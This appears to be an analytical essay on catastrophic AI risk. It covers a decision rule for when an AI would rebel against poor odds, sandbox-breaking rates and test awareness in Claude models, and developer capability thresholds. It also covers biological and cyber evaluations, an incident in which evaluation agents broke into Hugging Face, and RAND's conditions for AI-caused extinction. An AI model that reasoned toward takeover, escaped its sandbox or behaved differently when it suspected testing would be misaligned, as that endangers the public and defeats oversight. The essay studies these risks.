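An AI model that helps scientists design vaccines or find software flaws might also help someone cause a catastrophe. A small group could use it to overcome the difficulties that defeated Aum Shinrikyo, which would increase the number of actors capable of causing one. An AI system acting on its own could also become such an actor. In either case, the attacker would not have to be stronger than the governments opposing it, as long as it used a method that works against stronger defenders.

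### An AI that acts before it can win

Sotala points out that an AI that wanted to take over the world would have reason to act before it was almost sure to succeed if waiting were risky. Suppose two AI systems could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has a reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

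For example, suppose a system would have a 5 per cent chance of success today and a 40 per cent chance after another year of preparation. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will move first during that year, waiting leaves it with a chance of only 4 per cent. In general, let *q* be the chance of success now, *Q* the chance after waiting, and *h* the chance that a rival moves first. The system does better to act now if

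q > (1 − h)Q

An AI with a 5 per cent chance of taking over would fail 19 times out of 20. If one in five failed attempts killed ten million people, an attempt would have a 19 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without a takeover, nearly four times its chance of success. Such a system would have what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, but not a decisive one.

Sotala describes a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many developers build systems that are not yet very capable. Each system suspects that another may be stronger, so it rebels despite poor odds. People eventually contain them, but only after some have done catastrophic damage. Sotala adds that the turmoil could make it harder for governments to cooperate and plan ahead, so that the next failure does even more harm.

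The inequality leaves out the option of never rebelling. If a system values its present position a tenth as much as victory, and expects to lose everything if it fails, a 5 per cent chance of winning is not worth taking. This changes if rivals threaten that position, much as fear of a surprise attack can push a government to strike first. A system might also want less than the whole world. Sotala suggests that it could seek only enough independence to resist takeover by a more powerful AI.

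An AI system might not have to escape to do this. Its developers could release it for profit or because they wrongly thought it was safe. Or a company could follow its advice so regularly that no employee dared to overrule it.

Whether a capable system would attempt any of this depends on its inclinations, which developers try to measure separately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier and less capable Mythos 5. So a more capable model is not necessarily more likely to break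 out. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, and it may behave differently when it thinks it isn't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive tendencies in its models to act against their developers' wishes, but lists undetected awareness of testing as one limitation of that argument.

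### How developers word their limits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and it needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

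| Level | What the model has to make possible | What the wording compares this with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | A novice with basic relevant training can create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can produce a threat without human help | No stated baseline |
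| OpenAI High, cyber | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and use of important flaws | Existing bottlenecks on large-scale attacks |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or new attack strategies carried out from a general instruction | How well the targets are protected |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significant help with known weapons | What the user could do without the model |
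| Anthropic CB-2 | Significant help with novel weapons | What the user could do without the model |

The Critical level for biology has the most absolute wording, because it describes what somebody could do with the model regardless of how good other tools are. The High level for biology measures uplift, the extra ability a user gains compared with the tools of 2021.

Uplift compares an attacker who has the model with the same attacker without it. It leaves out the victims, so it differs from relative power in the sense used so far. A model could give a great deal of uplift for an attack that any competent defence would stop, and none to an expert who already knew how to kill millions. Uplift is more useful for estimating how many new holders of destructive capability a model creates.

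The fixed 2021 baseline matters because small increases in capability can add up across models. If each new model raises the number of people able to make a weapon by a fifth, no single increase looks alarming, but after ten releases the number has grown more than sixfold. A company that always used the latest available tools as its baseline might never find that it had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI mentions the world's defences mostly when explaining its thresholds. It says that a model at the High level for cyber might upset the current balance between attack and defence. At the Critical level for biology, it says, a new threat could kill millions of people, with "few available societal safeguards". OpenAI places a danger among those it tracks most closely only if the harm would be felt immediately, or would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. This requirement comes close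 to the practical sense of "absolute", though remedying a harm is different from preventing it.

If every office had clean air and every worker a good respirator, the same biological capability would be less dangerous, but this wording would still put the model at the Critical level. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a company can test its own model far more easily than the world's defences. But the company would have to revisit the threshold if those defences improved or weakened.

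OpenAI also sets its bar for harm much lower than ten million deaths. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an attack that killed 5,000 people would qualify. A model can therefore reach the Critical level without giving anyone the capability to meet an absolute threshold for catastrophe.

CB-2 may be stricter in this respect. In early 2026, Anthropic's policy described it as the ability to significantly help groups such as a moderately funded team with expert support make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. COVID-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in two years, so that bar was above ten million deaths. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026 to more closely match the danger it had in mind.

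Competitors' behaviour can affect what a company does once a model reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI has said since April 2025 that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument for this is that withholding a model achieves little if an attacker can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But two companies could each use the other's release as a reason to lower their own protections. Anthropic has promised some protections whatever its competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that these include access controls, security measures and software that blocks dangerous requests once a model reaches either of the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

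Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and a series of capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. It favoured basing those thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

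Limiting AI capability relative to human ability addresses the fear that humanity will lose control to a much more intelligent system. It does much less about dangers that arise at an absolute level of capability, since a system no more intelligent than a good virologist might still help someone start a pandemic. A general score like perplexity does not show whether a model has that skill, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests.

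### What the biological tests found

Several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it is weak evidence that the models would have given that help.

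Hong and colleagues tested this more directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks resembling the steps of work with a virus. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the workflow, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to be meaningful.

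The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In growing cells, for example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three successive, independent steps, success at all three would become about 2.7 times as likely, but the completion rates showed no such increase.

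The trial is good evidence that AI models in mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. This fits what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found about tacit knowledge. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. It would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026.

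Anthropic's own findings on those models are less reassuring. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged it had not reached CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision a "much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September, it reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty about CB-2.

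The newest model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026, and Anthropic decided that it too fell short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes results from an exercise in which experts had 16 hours to complete a difficult project with the model's help. Some worked on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and others on rare earths. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise, 13 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to misidentify minor variations on existing work as new ideas.

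If 16 hours is two working days, the experts worked about seven times as fast as they otherwise would have. This figure relies on the graders' estimates because the quoted results include no group working without the model. Finishing a plan 13 days earlier may also matter little to a group prepared to spend years on a weapon if the plan does not work or if most of the difficulty is in the laboratory. Zvi agrees with Anthropic's decision about CB-2 but complains that the company has not explained what result would have changed it. Without a figure set in advance, a model could cross the threshold through a series of small improvements without anyone deciding that it had.

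### Cyber tests with nobody defending

AI models have improved much more visibly at hacking. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text. Three months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a test that is closer to a real attack. The model must complete 32 steps in a simulated company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the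 next best model.

The institute warned that its network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. It therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Active defenders could greatly reduce the success rate. Suppose a security team has a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, independently of the others. The chance of getting through 32 steps is then about 19 per cent, which would reduce the model's success rate from 30 per cent to about 6 per cent. If the team has a 10 per cent chance at each step, the success rate falls to about 1 per cent.

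An attacker that can run many copies of a model may not mind such a low rate. With a 1 per cent chance against each of 100 similar companies, it has a 63 per cent chance of getting into at least one, which is enough for theft or ransom. A catastrophe would require lasting damage to a great many important targets at nearly the same time, and every team that noticed an attack could warn the rest.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. By September, after more testing, OpenAI was sure enough to apply the label. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI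 rated Critical. In November, the company gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws.

This definition describes what the model enables, but it doesn't establish an absolute threshold. A model can meet it by producing working exploits for "hardened" systems, meaning those whose owners have removed the obvious weaknesses. The model doesn't have to beat people who notice the intrusion, disconnect machines and restore backups, and the attack doesn't have to do any particular amount of damage.

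An accident in July 2026 provided some evidence from outside the laboratory. OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it within days, before OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible. The breach was serious but far from catastrophic, and it showed that AI agents can get into a real company that has its own security staff.

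### Giving defenders the first turn

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat rival states and terrorists as separate problems. A state might try to use AI to gain superiority over its rivals, but they expect the rivals to deter it by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Sabotage may work against a huge data centre visible to satellites, but is much less useful against a small group with a stolen copy of a model. To counter terrorists, they therefore want governments to track advanced chips, and companies to guard their models against theft and refuse dangerous requests.

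The case for restricting access rests on the claim that attackers have a large advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure. A disease spreads by itself, while a cure takes a long time to develop, and many viruses still have none. Infrastructure operators can take years or even decades to install software repairs, a delay known as "patch lag", because a plant cannot stop running, its equipment depends on old software, or the company that wrote the software has closed.

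Developers have tried to make improvements in AI favor defenders by giving them the strongest models first. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as highly severe. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI has sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes.

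*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos, which has fewer. In a test on 1,829 flaws already published by others, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent, compared with 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5.

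An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tried. If that is typical, at least one other model could find each of the remaining five in six. Defenders gain most from finding flaws that attackers would also have found. But an attacker who obtained the best model first could exploit the flaws that other models miss. The search is also far from over. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results.

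How much an early start helps depends mainly on how quickly defenders can use it. Suppose defenders get an AI model three months before attackers get an equally good one, and an attack takes another month to prepare. Under the timing model, any defender that finishes its repairs within four months is safe. A browser maker that finds a flaw and sends out a repair in two weeks has plenty of time, but a waterworks that takes three years to install a repair is exposed for 32 months.

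Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar exception for frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser. Lohn also finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence in cyberspace. He lists several advantages for defenders, including their ability to design their own networks and monitor them. AI could strengthen both abilities, and a waterworks could use it to isolate old equipment that the utility cannot repair.

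The evidence supports giving defenders early access to cyber models, at least for software they can repair quickly. It also supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that attackers can easily get into old infrastructure, but the death toll from an attack would still depend on how long repairs took.

Early access is less useful in biology because, although an AI model might design a vaccine in days, factories still need months to make billions of doses. Respirators and clean air could protect people without a cure, so attackers may have less of an advantage than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. But those defences also take time to build, so restricting the most dangerous biological abilities makes sense in the meantime.

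### From catastrophe to extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined whether an AI could kill everybody through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction by any of these routes, but they could not rule it out.

Causing extinction would take far more nuclear weapons than causing a catastrophe. Ten warheads on large cities could kill ten million people. The world has about 12,000 warheads, and the RAND researchers thought that even a war using all of them would probably leave survivors, because people live in so many different places. By that assessment, extinction would require more warheads than exist, over a thousand times as many as it would take to kill ten million people.

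A disease could come closer to causing extinction, but a pandemic that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave about 820,000 people alive. Some of them would be on remote islands or would have isolated themselves in time, and an attacker who wanted extinction would have to reach them. An AI trying to make the Earth uninhabitable with powerful greenhouse gases would have to produce them on an industrial scale, probably for years, without anybody stopping it.

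The RAND researchers concluded that an AI would need to meet four conditions to cause human extinction. It would need to have human extinction as a goal, control important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it while avoiding detection, and keep operating without people to maintain it.

These requirements make relative power matter again. A group that released a contagious disease would not have to survive to cause a catastrophe, but an AI trying to kill everybody might have to keep its factories running against opposition and then hunt down survivors who were hiding or fighting back. It would also need machines to repair its power stations and make new chips. Without those machines, it would stop working soon after the last technicians died, and any survivors it had not found would be safe from it.
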